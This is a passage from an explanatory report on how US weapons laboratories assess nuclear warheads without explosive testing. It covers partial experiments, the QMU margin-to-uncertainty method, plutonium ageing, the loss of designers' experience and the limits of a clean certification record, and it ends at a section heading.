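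In one such experiment, whose results Reis and colleagues cite, James Bailey's team heated iron to conditions close to those deep inside the Sun. The iron blocked 30 to 400 per cent more radiation than specialists' models predicted, depending on the wavelength. Nobody had previously been able to check the models under those conditions, so their agreement with one another had not shown that they were right.

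These machines test small, simple samples for very short times. The results limit how far designers can adjust the tables, but they do not show how the materials will mix or affect one another inside a device. GAO reports that Z is nearly thirty years old and that NNSA plans 40 upkeep projects there through about 2031, at an estimated cost of $118 million. NNSA and its contractors warned that without steady investment the machine could go partly or completely out of service.

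### Flying and shaking inert weapons

Engineers can test the rest of a warhead much more fully. They replace the nuclear parts with inert ones, load the weapon onto a real missile or aircraft, and record whether the arming and firing systems work. Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Deterrence* lists 32 recent flights:

| Weapons flown | How they flew | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| W78 and W87 | Land-based missiles | 5 |
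| W76 and W88 | Submarine-launched missiles | 12 |
| W80 | Air-launched cruise missile | 1 |
| B61 bombs | Aircraft | 14 |

Repeated flights can build up a statistical record, which nobody can do for the nuclear stages. Seven of the flights carried a W76. If all seven succeeded, that would not prove much, because a weapon that failed a third of the time would still succeed seven times in a row in about 6 per cent of cases. Seventy successes in a row would make even a failure rate of one in twenty unlikely, because a weapon with that rate would produce such a run less than 3 per cent of the time.

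In ground tests, engineers expose weapons and parts to heat, vibration, electrical surges and simulated lightning. Sandia reports completing 15 such test activities on the W80-4, a cruise missile warhead in development. Laboratories also use reactors and other radiation sources to check whether parts would survive a nearby nuclear explosion. *LLNL Tests Weapons-Grade Plutonium* (Collins, 2025) reports that Livermore used the National Ignition Facility to expose small plutonium samples from an old pit and a newly made one to fusion neutrons.

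Flights also supply data for simulation. Sandia has flown heavily instrumented re-entry bodies, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, to improve the models it uses to predict flight conditions. Its engineers already use those models for future weapons. They can still find out whether the models were wrong by flying the finished weapon later.

### Joining the parts

| Experiment | Conditions reached | Part of the code it checks | Conditions not reached |
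|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrodynamic test, DARHT | Full-scale implosion with a plutonium substitute | Explosives and motion of materials | Real plutonium and a chain reaction |
| Subcritical experiment, PULSE | Real plutonium under explosives | Plutonium's motion and density | Self-sustaining reaction and its heat |
| Gas-gun shot, JASPER | Strong shock in a small sample | Equation of state along one curve | Other temperatures and a whole device |
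| Pulsed-power shot, Z | High pressure or intense X-rays in a small sample | Equation of state and opacity | A whole device and full nuclear yield |
| Flight or environment test | Real flight, heat, shock or radiation | Structure, electronics and firing systems | Operation of the nuclear stages |

Each of these experiments checks a part or a stage, and none runs the whole sequence to full nuclear yield. DARHT experiments are full scale but use no plutonium, while PULSE experiments use plutonium in reduced amounts. A full-scale experiment with the full amount of plutonium would be a nuclear test. Scientists therefore rely on the code to combine the results.

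Researchers have to rely more on simulation once a chain reaction starts to grow. The reaction heats the plutonium, which expands, and the expansion slows the reaction. A subcritical experiment releases far too little nuclear energy to show this feedback. The secondary then needs X-rays from the primary, and no laboratory machine can supply them at full scale.

Suppose one machine drives another, and engineers have to test them separately. The first works. They have no power source strong enough to run the second at full input, so they test it at up to 10 units, and it works every time. If the first machine delivers 500 units once the two are connected, the engineers have not tested the second at the input it will receive, even though both machines passed every test.

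For an existing warhead, measurements kept from the tests of 1945 to 1992 (legacy test data) cover much of this gap. Those tests showed that the stages of the design worked together. If a refurbished primary implodes as the original did, and its plutonium has changed little, the later steps should receive nearly the same input. Exchange Monitor reports that the laboratories use supercomputers to compare subcritical results with the old test data. The partial experiments are then used to detect differences from a design that worked, which is an easier task.

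Joseph Martz, who began at Los Alamos in the testing era, told Gibson that nuclear testing was "the world's biggest shortcut", because with it designers did not have to understand every detail. A nuclear test also included the connections between stages and any process the designers had overlooked, both of which partial experiments can miss.

The laboratories already plan to use partial experiments on new designs. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests money for hydrodynamic tests to support future certification of new weapon concepts, and to prepare two new designs for ground tests and a development flight. Such tests could find a primary that implodes unevenly or electronics that fail in flight. The laboratories would still have only the codes and nuclear tests of other designs to predict how the nuclear stages affect one another.

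## How the laboratories put a number on confidence

Every year the laboratory directors must assess each warhead using simulations, partial experiments and old test results. In 2001 Los Alamos and Livermore began developing a common method, quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). For each critical stage of a warhead's operation, scientists estimate how far the warhead is from failing and divide that margin by its uncertainty. A large ratio is a reason for confidence in the warhead, but it doesn't give the warhead's failure rate.

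### What nuclear tests could prove

The reliability of a type of weapon is the proportion that would work. Suppose engineers fire one weapon and it works. If only 5 per cent of the weapons would work, the test would still succeed one time in twenty. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, a single success therefore shows only that reliability is at least 5 per cent.

To show that a type is at least 90 per cent reliable, the engineers need 29 successes in a row. A type that is exactly 90 per cent reliable would produce such a run with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent, just under the 5 per cent that the standard allows. Showing 99 per cent reliability takes 299 successes in a row.

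In the last decade of testing, the laboratories tested about one stockpile weapon a year, so testing a single type 29 times would have taken about 29 years. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported in 2002 that the tests also did not cover the range of conditions each design might meet in service. According to Miller, designers had to alter nearly every stockpile weapon they tested, sometimes extensively. He concludes that nuclear weapons "were never certified by nuclear tests". Experts certified them using test results, calculations and other evidence.

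A test can be valuable even though Miller is right about the statistics, because one unexpected yield is enough to show that a calculation was wrong. Designers used tests mainly to check their physics and codes, and a ratio calculated with the same codes cannot provide that check.

*Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), Livermore's introductory guide to QMU, explains that reports to the Pentagon assert a reliability of 1.0 for the nuclear stages, for lack of data to measure it. Until the mid-1960s the reports also gave a statistical confidence level for the whole weapon. Officials dropped the confidence level because they had no sound way to measure the uncertainty in expert judgements and did not want to imply that they did. QMU was a new attempt to put numbers on uncertainties that depend partly on judgement.

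In *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, Fetter (1992) distinguished reliability, which enough tests can measure, from confidence, which is what the people responsible for the weapons believe. He warned that without tests, scientists might have complete confidence in weapons that would fail, or lose confidence in weapons that would work.

### Gates and cliffs

JASON reviewed QMU in the summer of 2004. Its report, *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), explains the idea with a petrol engine. A spark with slightly too little energy doesn't ignite the fuel, but any spark with enough energy produces almost the same result. Weapon scientists call the steep drop between success and failure a cliff. They call a step that a device must pass in this way a gate. One gate in a warhead is the primary's yield, which has to be high enough to drive the secondary.

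To apply QMU, experts first list the gates. For each gate they choose a quantity that decides whether it succeeds, such as the primary's yield, and estimate two values. The threshold *T* is the lowest value at which the next stage would still work. The expected value *V* is what the warhead should deliver under the worst conditions it might meet in service, often when it is old and cold. The margin is the difference between them:

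*M* = *V* − *T*

Both estimates are uncertain because measurements have errors, the models are incomplete and manufactured parts vary. Livermore's guide combines the uncertainty in the expected value, *U*ᵥ, with the uncertainty in the threshold, *U*ₜ:

*U* = √(*U*ᵥ² + *U*ₜ²)

This gives a smaller total than simple addition, because independent errors rarely all go in the same direction. The scientists then divide *M* by *U*. If the ratio is only slightly above 1, a modest mistake in either estimate could mean failure. Raboin treats a ratio above 3 as high confidence and one below 2 as a reason for further study.

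Old nuclear tests are of limited help in finding a threshold because designers rarely fired a device close to the point of failure, as the National Academies noted in their 2009 review of QMU for Congress. The laboratories therefore rely heavily on the codes to estimate how close a warhead is to failing.

For most of the failure modes that JASON heard about, the ratio was between 2 and 10. Eardley and colleagues also describe a component whose ratio was unsatisfactory. The laboratory changed the design to raise it and accepted a slightly lower ratio for another component. Los Alamos later made two design changes to increase the margin of the primary in the W88, a submarine missile warhead, after analysing it with QMU. The method helped the laboratories find weak points and decide where to spend money, but they could not use it to state a failure rate.

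QMU's coverage was narrow at first. According to *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, the laboratories explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure for each warhead in the 2007 annual assessment: whether the primary would produce enough yield to drive the secondary. The directors based their confidence in everything else on older methods.

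### One device, several ratios

The ratio looks precise, but it depends on definitions. The National Academies use an invented example of an electrical part that needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5. The circuit supplies 150 volts, give or take 10, so the margin is 50. Different conventions give quite different ratios for this part:

| Convention | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Add the uncertainties | 50 / (10 + 5) | 3.3 |
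| Treat them as independent | 50 / √(10² + 5²) | 4.5 |
| Treat them as independent, then double the total to be cautious | 50 / 22.4 | 2.2 |
| Add them, and also subtract the total from the margin | (50 − 15) / 15 | 2.3 |

The third row reflects a disagreement over whether *U* should mean one standard deviation, a statistical measure of spread, or two. The National Academies found that the laboratories had no accepted rule. JASON used the definition in the last row, which gives a ratio exactly 1 lower than the ordinary definition with the same *U*.

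Even with agreed definitions, the result can depend on which quantity the analyst chooses. Raboin's guide gives the example of a loaded beam. An engineer can compare the bending force on the beam with the force it can carry, or the stress in the material with the material's strength. Both comparisons describe the same failure, but with the guide's figures, the ratio is about 2.5 for force and 3.5 for stress. Only the stress ratio is above Livermore's threshold for high confidence.

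Federal auditors found differences of this kind in practice. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) reports that Livermore calculated a single ratio for an important failure mode of the W80, a cruise missile warhead. Livermore officials admitted that their way of combining uncertainties had limited scientific support. Los Alamos preferred not to give a single ratio for the W76, partly because the Pentagon might think the method more formal than it was. Sandia's staff said that the other two laboratories had left them out of developing the method. The paper that introduced QMU in 2003 required margins to exceed uncertainties "significantly" but did not define the word.

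NNSA replied that the laboratories were already using QMU effectively and that their approaches complemented each other. It argued that scientists can be more confident of an answer if they reach it in several ways. That is a good argument for separate calculations but not for separate definitions, because reviewers cannot tell whether two answers agree if the laboratories define *U* differently. In 2009 the National Academies called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and wanted the laboratories to keep exploring different ways of estimating uncertainty, but to agree on what their terms meant.

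Sandia's scientists objected to relying on the ratio at all. In *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) insist that QMU is a method for producing evidence and should not be reduced to numbers. A ratio alone doesn't show how analysts estimated the uncertainty, including how much of it comes from variation between weapons and how much from ignorance. They recommend that officials use QMU as one source of information and state where they are relying on judgement.

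### What a new design does to the ratio

Suppose an existing warhead has a margin of 20 at one gate, in arbitrary units, and an uncertainty of 8. The ratio is 2.5. Designers propose a new warhead with the same margin, but it lies outside the range of past tests, and they estimate that this extrapolation adds an error of 15. If the new error is independent of the old ones, the total uncertainty is

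*U* = √(8² + 15²) = 17

and the ratio falls to 20/17, or about 1.2. To restore it to 2.5, the designers need a margin of 2.5 × 17 = 42.5, more than twice the original. Learning more about the old warhead would hardly help. Even if scientists eliminated the original uncertainty of 8, *U* would still be 15 and the ratio only 1.3.

If the designers added the two uncertainties instead, *U* would be 23 and the ratio 0.9. The uncertainty would exceed the margin, so the warhead would fail a requirement that it passes under the other convention.

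Designers of untested warheads therefore look for large margins. Existing American missile warheads have relatively small ones, because their designers wanted the highest yield from the least size and weight. If the military accepts a heavier warhead for the same yield, designers have more room to increase the margin.

But Eardley and colleagues point out that a change that increases the margin can also add uncertainty. Suppose the redesign that raises the margin to 42.5 also makes the new warhead less like anything tested, so the extrapolation error grows from 15 to 25. The total uncertainty is then 26 and the ratio only 1.6. Extra margin helps most when it comes from changing something designers already understand well.

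Congress asked the National Academies whether QMU could support the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed design that was to enter service without a nuclear test. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify such a warhead if it was "close" enough to designs that had worked in tests. Its margin-to-uncertainty ratios should be above about 3. The committee much preferred a design that fell between tested ones to one outside their range, and wanted any changes to move the warhead away from cliffs.

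The difficulty is that the laboratories had no agreed way to measure closeness. The committee said they clearly needed one but could not offer a credible one itself. It suggested they might adapt formulas that statisticians use to measure the distance between sets of data, and check any definition against past warhead problems and their solutions. Even then, it expected closeness to depend substantially on expert judgement.

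New features also create new ways to fail, and a change that improves one gate can worsen another. For example, a change that increases a primary's yield may reduce the safety margin against a nuclear explosion in an accident. A designer who looks only at the ratio for yield would miss this.

### The judgement inside the uncertainty

Of the numbers in the example, the extrapolation error of 15 matters most and is the hardest to justify. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* says that it is "not clear" how to estimate a simulation's accuracy for an experiment that nobody has done, and that any such estimate relies heavily on expert judgement. If the error is really 30, the warhead with the enlarged margin of 42.5 has a ratio of 1.4, rather than the 2.5 the designers believe it has.

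Judgement also affects the ratios of existing warheads. The laboratories mostly estimated uncertainty from the spread of repeated simulations. Analysts chose which inputs to vary and over what range. In the work they showed the committee, they treated every value in the range as equally likely. The committee found that the laboratories did not estimate the error from dividing a device into cells of limited size. It also identified four adjustable parameters that together represented the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

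JASON proposed checking the experts against their record. After informal conversations at the laboratories, its members estimated that about 24 American nuclear tests, roughly 2 per cent, had confounded their planners. Nobody had gone through the records to confirm this figure. It also comes from a period when the result of each test could correct the calculations for the next, so it does not measure how often experts would be wrong after decades without that correction. JASON also noted that NASA once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in a hundred thousand. The actual rate was about one in every fifty to a hundred flights.

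Fetter foresaw that scientists might become more confident without tests, because no experiment would prove them wrong, and that those who most wanted experimental proof might leave the laboratories. Miller trusts the stewardship programme but also names overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories. He does not think a few demonstration tests would cure it, because they would probably succeed and might make the designers even more confident. He proposes a thorough outside review of the basis for confidence, and says the last one was in 1999.

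### Errors that all the codes share

Peer review is the laboratories' main defence against mistaken judgement. Miller says that a team from the other design laboratory makes its own calculations for each warhead and presents them to the responsible director. Another panel of weapons experts reviews the evidence for Strategic Command. The National Academies strongly favoured reviews between laboratories because the reviewers would bring different codes and methods.

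A second code can reveal a programming mistake or a poor approximation in the first, but it is much less useful if both contain the same error. Suppose each laboratory's prediction has an independent error of 6 and a shared error of 8. The total uncertainty of one prediction is √(6² + 8²) = 10. Averaging the two predictions reduces the independent part to about 4.2, but the total is still 9.1. Averaging the predictions of a hundred such codes would reduce the total only to 8.0. Comparing the codes would not reveal the shared error, because it shifts every prediction by the same amount.

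The laboratories have good reason to worry about shared errors. Miller notes that a warhead may have several assessments but only one set of data. Scientists at both laboratories learned from the same nuclear tests, and a process nobody knows about will be missing from every code. The iron experiment on Sandia's Z machine exposed a shared error of this kind.

Shared errors also undermine the formula for *U*, which assumes that the uncertainties are independent. If the same wrong material property makes a warhead's expected yield too high and its threshold too low, the two errors add together. The formula instead adds their squares and takes the square root, which understates the total. The best remedy is a measurement that does not depend on any weapon code, such as a gas-gun shot, but no such measurement covers a whole device.

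### Failures that nobody listed

Scientists calculate a ratio for each failure mode on their list, so a missing one has no ratio, and good ratios for the others are no evidence about it. Raboin calls such an omission the most serious of the unknowns. Analysts can increase *U* to allow for errors they have not identified, but this only makes them more cautious about the failure modes already on the list.

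In 2005, JASON described compiling a complete list of gates and failure modes as an urgent task. Four years later, the National Academies found that the list was still incomplete, as were the margins and uncertainties for some of the gates on it.

JASON also argued that worries about unknown failures should not halt stewardship, because anyone could use such worries to reject all evidence except a new nuclear test. It wrote that designers by then understood nearly everything in nuclear weapon design at least qualitatively. JASON was more concerned that this knowledge would disappear as older designers retired.

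This reply is strong for existing warheads because their designs have already passed every gate in a nuclear test, including any that scientists have not listed. Scientists therefore need to list only what may have changed since the test. For a new design, they need a complete list from the start, and experience with older designs is a weaker guide the more the new one differs from them.

### Whether the ratio is a probability

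Converting the ratio into a chance of failure requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve and *U* is one standard deviation, a ratio of 2.5 means a 0.6 per cent chance of failing at that gate. But nobody knows that the errors follow a bell curve. JASON mentions the Lorentzian curve, which looks similar in the middle but makes large errors far more common. If *U* is the half-width of that curve, a ratio of 2.5 means a 12 per cent chance of failure, and reducing the chance to 0.6 per cent would take a ratio of about 51.

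The two curves differ mainly in their tails, which describe rare, large errors. Analysts would need a great many tests to tell which curve is right, and the laboratories have too few for the nuclear stages. Raboin, who says Livermore uses the bell curve for convenience, advises analysts to choose cautious values for *U* instead of trying to calculate the tails exactly.

A warhead also has to pass every gate. If there were ten gates, each with an independent 0.6 per cent chance of failure, the chance of failing at least one would be about 6 per cent. In practice the gates are not independent, because a primary that barely passes one may reach the next in a weaker state. In 2004 a council of NNSA's scientific advisers said it had seen no method, even in principle, for turning the separate margins and uncertainties into an overall probability that the warhead would work. Los Alamos and Livermore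 told GAO that they do not try to calculate that probability. They check that the margin exceeds the uncertainty at each gate and rely on expert judgement to assess the warhead as a whole.

That reply is reasonable, but it means the President cannot infer from a high ratio how many weapons would work. The National Academies show why this matters with two hypothetical stockpiles. In the first, manufacturing varies, and 10 per cent of the weapons are duds. In the second, all the weapons are practically identical, and there is a 10 per cent chance that scientists have misjudged a property of the materials and none of them will work. A single weapon from either stockpile has a 90 per cent chance of working. Firing two raises the chance that at least one works to 99 per cent in the first stockpile but leaves it at 90 per cent in the second.

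A mistake in an untested design would affect every copy, so building more copies would not protect against it. Using different designs can help. Fetter noted that the Trident II submarine missile would carry two very different types of warhead, so the Navy could rely more on one if it lost confidence in the other. Both types had undergone nuclear tests. Two untested types would offer less protection, because designers could have made the same mistake in both if they used the same codes.

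## What thirty years without tests show about existing warheads

The heads of the weapons laboratories and of Strategic Command wrote their first annual letters on the stockpile in 1996. By the end of 2025 they had done this about thirty times without asking for a nuclear test. In that time the laboratories refurbished several types of warhead, and outside scientists with access to secret design information reviewed the work and mostly approved of it. This is strong evidence that simulation and partial experiments can sustain expert confidence in tested designs, but weaker evidence that the warheads would work, because nobody exploded one in those years to check.

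The letters also contain complaints. The National Research Council's report *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) describes the 2009 letters, in which all the laboratory directors wrote that certification did not require a test at that time. They also objected to tight budgets, postponed refurbishments and late inspection data, and warned that confidence would decline if these problems continued. Such warnings helped the laboratories ask for more money, so they are only modest evidence that the directors were candid.

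### Refurbished warheads

A life extension programme refurbishes an existing type of warhead to keep it in service for decades more. Replacing electronics and other non-nuclear parts is uncontroversial. For the nuclear stages, the National Research Council distinguishes three options: refurbishing a stage with nearly identical parts, reusing parts from another design that has been in service, or replacing parts with ones based on a tested design but somewhat different from it.

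The laboratories began cautiously, modifying the nuclear stages of the W87, a land-based missile warhead, to make it more reliable and improve its long-term integrity. The submarine-launched W76 needed more work, including new primary parts made to the original specifications. The W76 also contained a material code-named Fogbank, which the factories had stopped making in the mid-1990s. Restoring an approved production process took substantial effort and was not complete until 2008.

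The plan for the B61 bomb included modest changes to its nuclear stages. JASON reviewed the plan in 2012, and *JASON on the B61 Life Extension Program* (Young, 2013) describes the assessment as relatively positive. In September 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that its Y-12 plant in Tennessee had finished the sealed units that hold the secondaries for a later variant, the B61-13, seven months early.

The W76-2 is a lower-yield modification of the refurbished W76. The Pentagon called for it in its 2018 nuclear policy review. NNSA completed the first production unit on 22 February 2019, according to Defense Daily's *Department of Energy Says First Low-Yield, Sub-Launched Nuke Warhead is Ready*, and the Department of Energy certified it without a nuclear test.

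The laboratories can therefore give a warhead a new military characteristic without exploding it. But the government has not published the technical basis for certifying the W76-2, so outsiders cannot tell how much it differs from tested designs. The case is consistent with the National Research Council's judgement that nuclear states can probably make modifications without testing if these "fall within the design range of their test experience", but it is not evidence about designs outside that range.

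The council's report is the broadest public review of the programme. In 2002 an earlier committee advised against changing the nuclear components. Ten years later, the new committee found that the laboratories' abilities had improved more than its predecessor expected. It judged the life extensions satisfactory and considered reuse and replacement realistic options. It also thought the United States could maintain a reliable stockpile without tests for the foreseeable future, provided the government paid for inspections, experiments, modern factories and capable staff.

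### Whether small changes add up

Ageing and refurbishment both make a warhead slightly different from the one designers tested. Sceptics worry that these differences could together cause a failure even if each is harmless alone. In the earlier invented example, a warhead had a margin of 20 and an uncertainty of 8. If ten changes each add an independent uncertainty of 2, the total is √(8² + 10 × 2²) = 10.2, about half the margin. If all ten errors are in the same direction, they add up to 20, and the total is √(8² + 20²) = 21.5, which exceeds the margin.

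JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009), which NNSA requested, reports "no evidence" that accumulated changes had increased the risk to certification of deployed warheads. The group expected that methods like those already in use could extend the warheads' lifetimes by decades with no loss of confidence. Its members had access to classified design information, according to Arms Control Today's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*.

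The National Research Council later pointed out that ageing is the only physical change that accumulates from year to year in the nuclear stages. A life extension can remove its effects by installing new parts, but refurbishment raises a separate concern because those parts may differ from the ones in the tested device. In a 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to the Senate, JASON warned that some ways of increasing a warhead's margin could move the stockpile away from the tests that laboratories had used to certify it.

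JASON's 2009 summary also reports that some warheads had stayed certified only after their military requirements were changed. JASON attributed these changes to a better understanding of how the original weapons performed, not to ageing or refurbishment. It thought life extensions could meet all but one of the original major requirements. Part of the good record therefore comes from changing the requirements. But the changes also show that scientists had corrected, without tests, mistakes about performance that had persisted through the testing era.

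The laboratory directors thought readers were taking too much comfort from the summary. Lugo (2010), in *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary*, quotes their letters to Congress. Miller, then director of Livermore, wrote that the findings, read without the classified report, understated the challenges and risks. Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos agreed with JASON in general, but said nobody could assume that future knowledge would increase confidence, because that knowledge was "fundamentally unknowable in advance".

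Sandia's director went further. In *Response to Request Regarding JASON Report on Life Extension Options*, Hunter (2010) argued that the finding about accumulated changes did not apply to non-nuclear parts, and so not to the warhead as a whole. He wanted modern replacements for those parts and considered relaxing requirements unsustainable. The Arms Control Association counters in *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* that none of the letters contradicted JASON's fundamental finding about lifetimes. That is fair for the nuclear stages. Hunter's objection matters for maintaining the arsenal, but it matters less for whether simulation can replace nuclear tests, because engineers can test non-nuclear parts directly.

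### What inspectors have found

The laboratories learn about many problems through surveillance, the regular inspection of warheads taken from service. Technicians X-ray some and dismantle others. When the programme began in 1958, its planners set the number of inspections so that technicians would probably find a production defect within two years. Inspecting 22 warheads of one type gives a 90 per cent chance of finding a defect that affects a tenth of them, but only a 20 per cent chance if it affects one in a hundred.

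NNSA opens a "significant finding investigation" when an anomaly might matter. In a 2018 talk, Roy Schwitters, a physicist who chaired JASON during its 2006 study of pits, showed the agency's yearly count of these investigations. The public reviews do not list the defects. The National Research Council states that the laboratories solved "a number of weapons issues" found during surveillance and design work, and that their success impressed its committee.

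A few cases are public, including changes that increased the margin of the W88's primary and the diagnosis of a failing safety part in the W76-1. They show that analysts can find real weaknesses without a nuclear test. But outsiders cannot tell how many other defects were serious, or how the laboratories established that each repair was adequate.

The record also depends on the inspections, since a year with few reported defects is less reassuring if inspectors looked at fewer warheads. In 2009 JASON warned that surveillance was "becoming inadequate", and the National Research Council found that it had not been providing the data designers would need. Surveillance funding had fallen from $195 million in 2007 to $158 million in 2009, before the 2011 budget raised it to $239 million.

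### How plutonium ages

The plutonium in a pit slowly changes as its atoms decay. In 2006 the laboratories estimated how long pits would last, and scientists can now compare that estimate with twenty years of newer measurements.

In *Pit Lifetime*, Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) reviewed the estimate for JASON. The laboratories had based it on simulations, material experiments and data from old nuclear tests, which included pits of various ages. The reviewers concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years as far as plutonium ageing was concerned, and that the others had shorter assessed lifetimes but clear remedies. They found no evidence in the test data of ageing that would harm the stockpile within a century.

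In this method, a pit reaches the end of its life when the warhead's margin shrinks to the size of the uncertainty. If ageing reduces the margin by 0.1 a year in the warhead with a margin of 20 and an uncertainty of 8, and scientists know that rate exactly, the lifetime is (20 − 8)/0.1 = 120 years. If their estimate of the rate could be wrong by 0.1, the uncertainty after *t* years is √(8² + (0.1*t*)²), and the margin falls to that level after 84 years, even though the plutonium ages no faster.

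The estimated lifetime is much more sensitive to uncertainty when the margin is small. With a margin of 9, an initial uncertainty of 8 and an exactly known rate, the lifetime is 10 years. Raising the initial uncertainty to 8.5 cuts it to 5 years. Hemley and colleagues therefore wanted more work on the warheads with low margins, for which different ways of handling errors give different lifetimes.

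The laboratories also made plutonium samples that age faster than normal. The reviewers wanted samples with the equivalent of a century or more of ageing, so that estimates would be "an interpolation rather than an extrapolation". Scientists can measure this artificially aged plutonium before any warhead contains plutonium that old, but they have no similar way to observe the full explosion of a new design in advance.

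Many of the early measurements, however, tested the metal's strength under slow loads, and Hemley and colleagues considered their relevance to an implosion unclear. In its 2019 letter, JASON reported no impending problem but warned that assessing aged pits could take codes outside their "domain of validity". JASON also thought the laboratories had given ageing research too little priority, and urged the government to resume making pits as quickly as possible.

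NNSA began a ten-year research plan in 2021, and JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reviews the first half. Tests of plutonium before 2010 had shown no degradation relevant to performance, but later tests found some effects. JASON judged that the plutonium was ageing slowly and that the changes did not cast doubt on present performance. It described some statistical analyses of historical data as "multivariate, difficult, and risky", especially when the original experiments were not designed to identify the effect being studied.

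JASON's conclusion was inconvenient for NNSA. Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026) reports that the agency had cited the group's 2019 letter as part of its justification for its pit production plans. NNSA released the summary on 7 August 2026 but withheld the full report. It had first tried to withhold the summary too, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026).

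The 2006 forecast has therefore held up so far, although ageing is now measurable. The laboratories expect to update their assessments for each weapon by 2030. Besides plutonium, NNSA lists ageing explosives, other organic materials and corrosion as factors in a warhead's reliability.

### The claim of better understanding

Supporters of stewardship often say that scientists understand warheads better now than when they were testing them. Frank Klotz, then head of NNSA, said at an anniversary event in 2015 that scientists could simulate every aspect of a weapon and had more detailed knowledge than explosive testing could have given them. Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015) also quotes Livermore's director, William Goldstein, who credited repeated comparison of models with experiments and the laboratories' reviews of each other's work.

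In NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, a former NNSA chief scientist makes the same claim and bases it on the limits of nuclear tests that Miller describes, including how little the tests taught designers about why a device worked.

The people who make the claim ran the programme, but they can point to specific discoveries that the laboratories had not made in decades of testing, namely the solution to the energy balance problem and the corrected estimates of performance.

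Explaining past tests better does not show how a warhead would perform today, so the former chief scientist goes too far in concluding that present methods ensure reliability "more than explosive testing ever did". Schwitters is more careful, judging that stewardship has succeeded to date but that simulation cannot capture the small physical scales thought to matter for ageing. He wants new subcritical experiments partly because scientists can repeat them, unlike the old nuclear tests.

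### Why the clean record proves less than it seems to

Thirty years of letters without a request for a test do not count as thirty independent successes, because an error shared by all the codes could affect every letter in the same way.

The value of a clean record depends on how likely the methods were to reveal a flaw. Suppose one type of warhead initially has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If inspections, experiments and analysis would reveal such a flaw 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing reduces its probability to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2 per cent. If they would reveal it only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.90), or about 9 per cent. Repeating the same methods for another thirty years would hardly help if they kept missing the flaw for the same reason.

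The record is thus fairly good evidence that cracks, corrosion and faulty parts are not widespread, but it is poor evidence against an unknown effect that appears only after the chain reaction begins. The main evidence against such an effect is still the success of the original tests.

Checking warheads directly with an explosive test would also take time. NNSA estimated in 2009 that it could conduct a test with very limited technical aims within 18 months, but only if the government waived some regulations and laws. It was more confident that it could achieve specific technical objectives within 36 months.

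### Designers who have never seen a test

A designer who was 30 at the last American test is 64 in 2026. The National Research Council cites figures showing that 40 per cent of the laboratories' essential workers were over 50 by 2009, up from 34 per cent a decade earlier. Its committee wanted new scientists to work alongside people with direct experience of design and testing before those people left.

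In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designers depend on tacit knowledge, meaning skills learned through practice and from colleagues that cannot be fully written down. An archive can preserve drawings and codes, but not necessarily a designer's sense of when to distrust a calculation. If no new generation acquires that judgement, a country could lose some of its ability to design nuclear weapons.

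Manufacturing offers some support for their argument. Besides the trouble with Fogbank, NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) reports that the country has regained the ability to produce another specialised weapons material. In both cases, losing the capability was costly but reversible. However, people making a material can examine a new batch to see whether they have succeeded, while a designer who misjudges the last stages of a nuclear explosion has no comparable way to discover the mistake without explosive tests.

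In 2009, Kristensen and Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists challenged the argument about lost design skills. They wrote that it assumes the country will need sophisticated new weapons, that maintenance cannot preserve the skills to design them, and that nobody can write those skills down. They thought none of this was necessarily true, and that much depends on what the government wants its weapons to do.

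Their reply is stronger for old warheads than for new ones, because maintaining a design mainly requires people to recognise harmful changes in it. Someone without test experience can also improve on the testers' work. Hurricane, who joined Livermore in 1998, six years after the last test, led the team that solved the energy balance problem.

A more recent complaint is that designers rely too much on computers. Scheber (2025), in *Responsive Infrastructure*, quotes an experienced designer: "The codes always lie." Scheber argues that newcomers need experiments to learn where the codes are unreliable and why. One designer recommended about twelve hydrodynamic tests a year, but the laboratories conducted four in 2013 and seven in 2014. Scheber counts four at DARHT in 2023, and only one subcritical experiment in 2024.

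Scheber wants more experiments, work on prototype or new warheads, and readiness to conduct a nuclear test within two years. The laboratories could fix the shortage of experiments without nuclear testing by doing more of the permitted kinds.

He also cites Miller, who defends stewardship but called the completed life extensions "modest" in complexity and said they took a long time and often ran into significant difficulties. If modest changes to tested warheads were this hard, success with them is weak evidence of how well the laboratories could predict the effects of large changes.

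## How often untested designs surprised their makers

Before 1992, designers regularly predicted what a new device would do and then exploded it, so their record is better evidence about large changes than life extensions provide. It gives a rough measure of how far to trust a prediction that nobody can check. Designers correctly predicted that the first uranium bomb would work, and the United States used it in war without a full test. Their prediction for the largest American explosion was off by a factor of about two. Decades later, a cruise missile warhead that had passed its earlier checks failed its final proof test.

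### Hiroshima and South Africa

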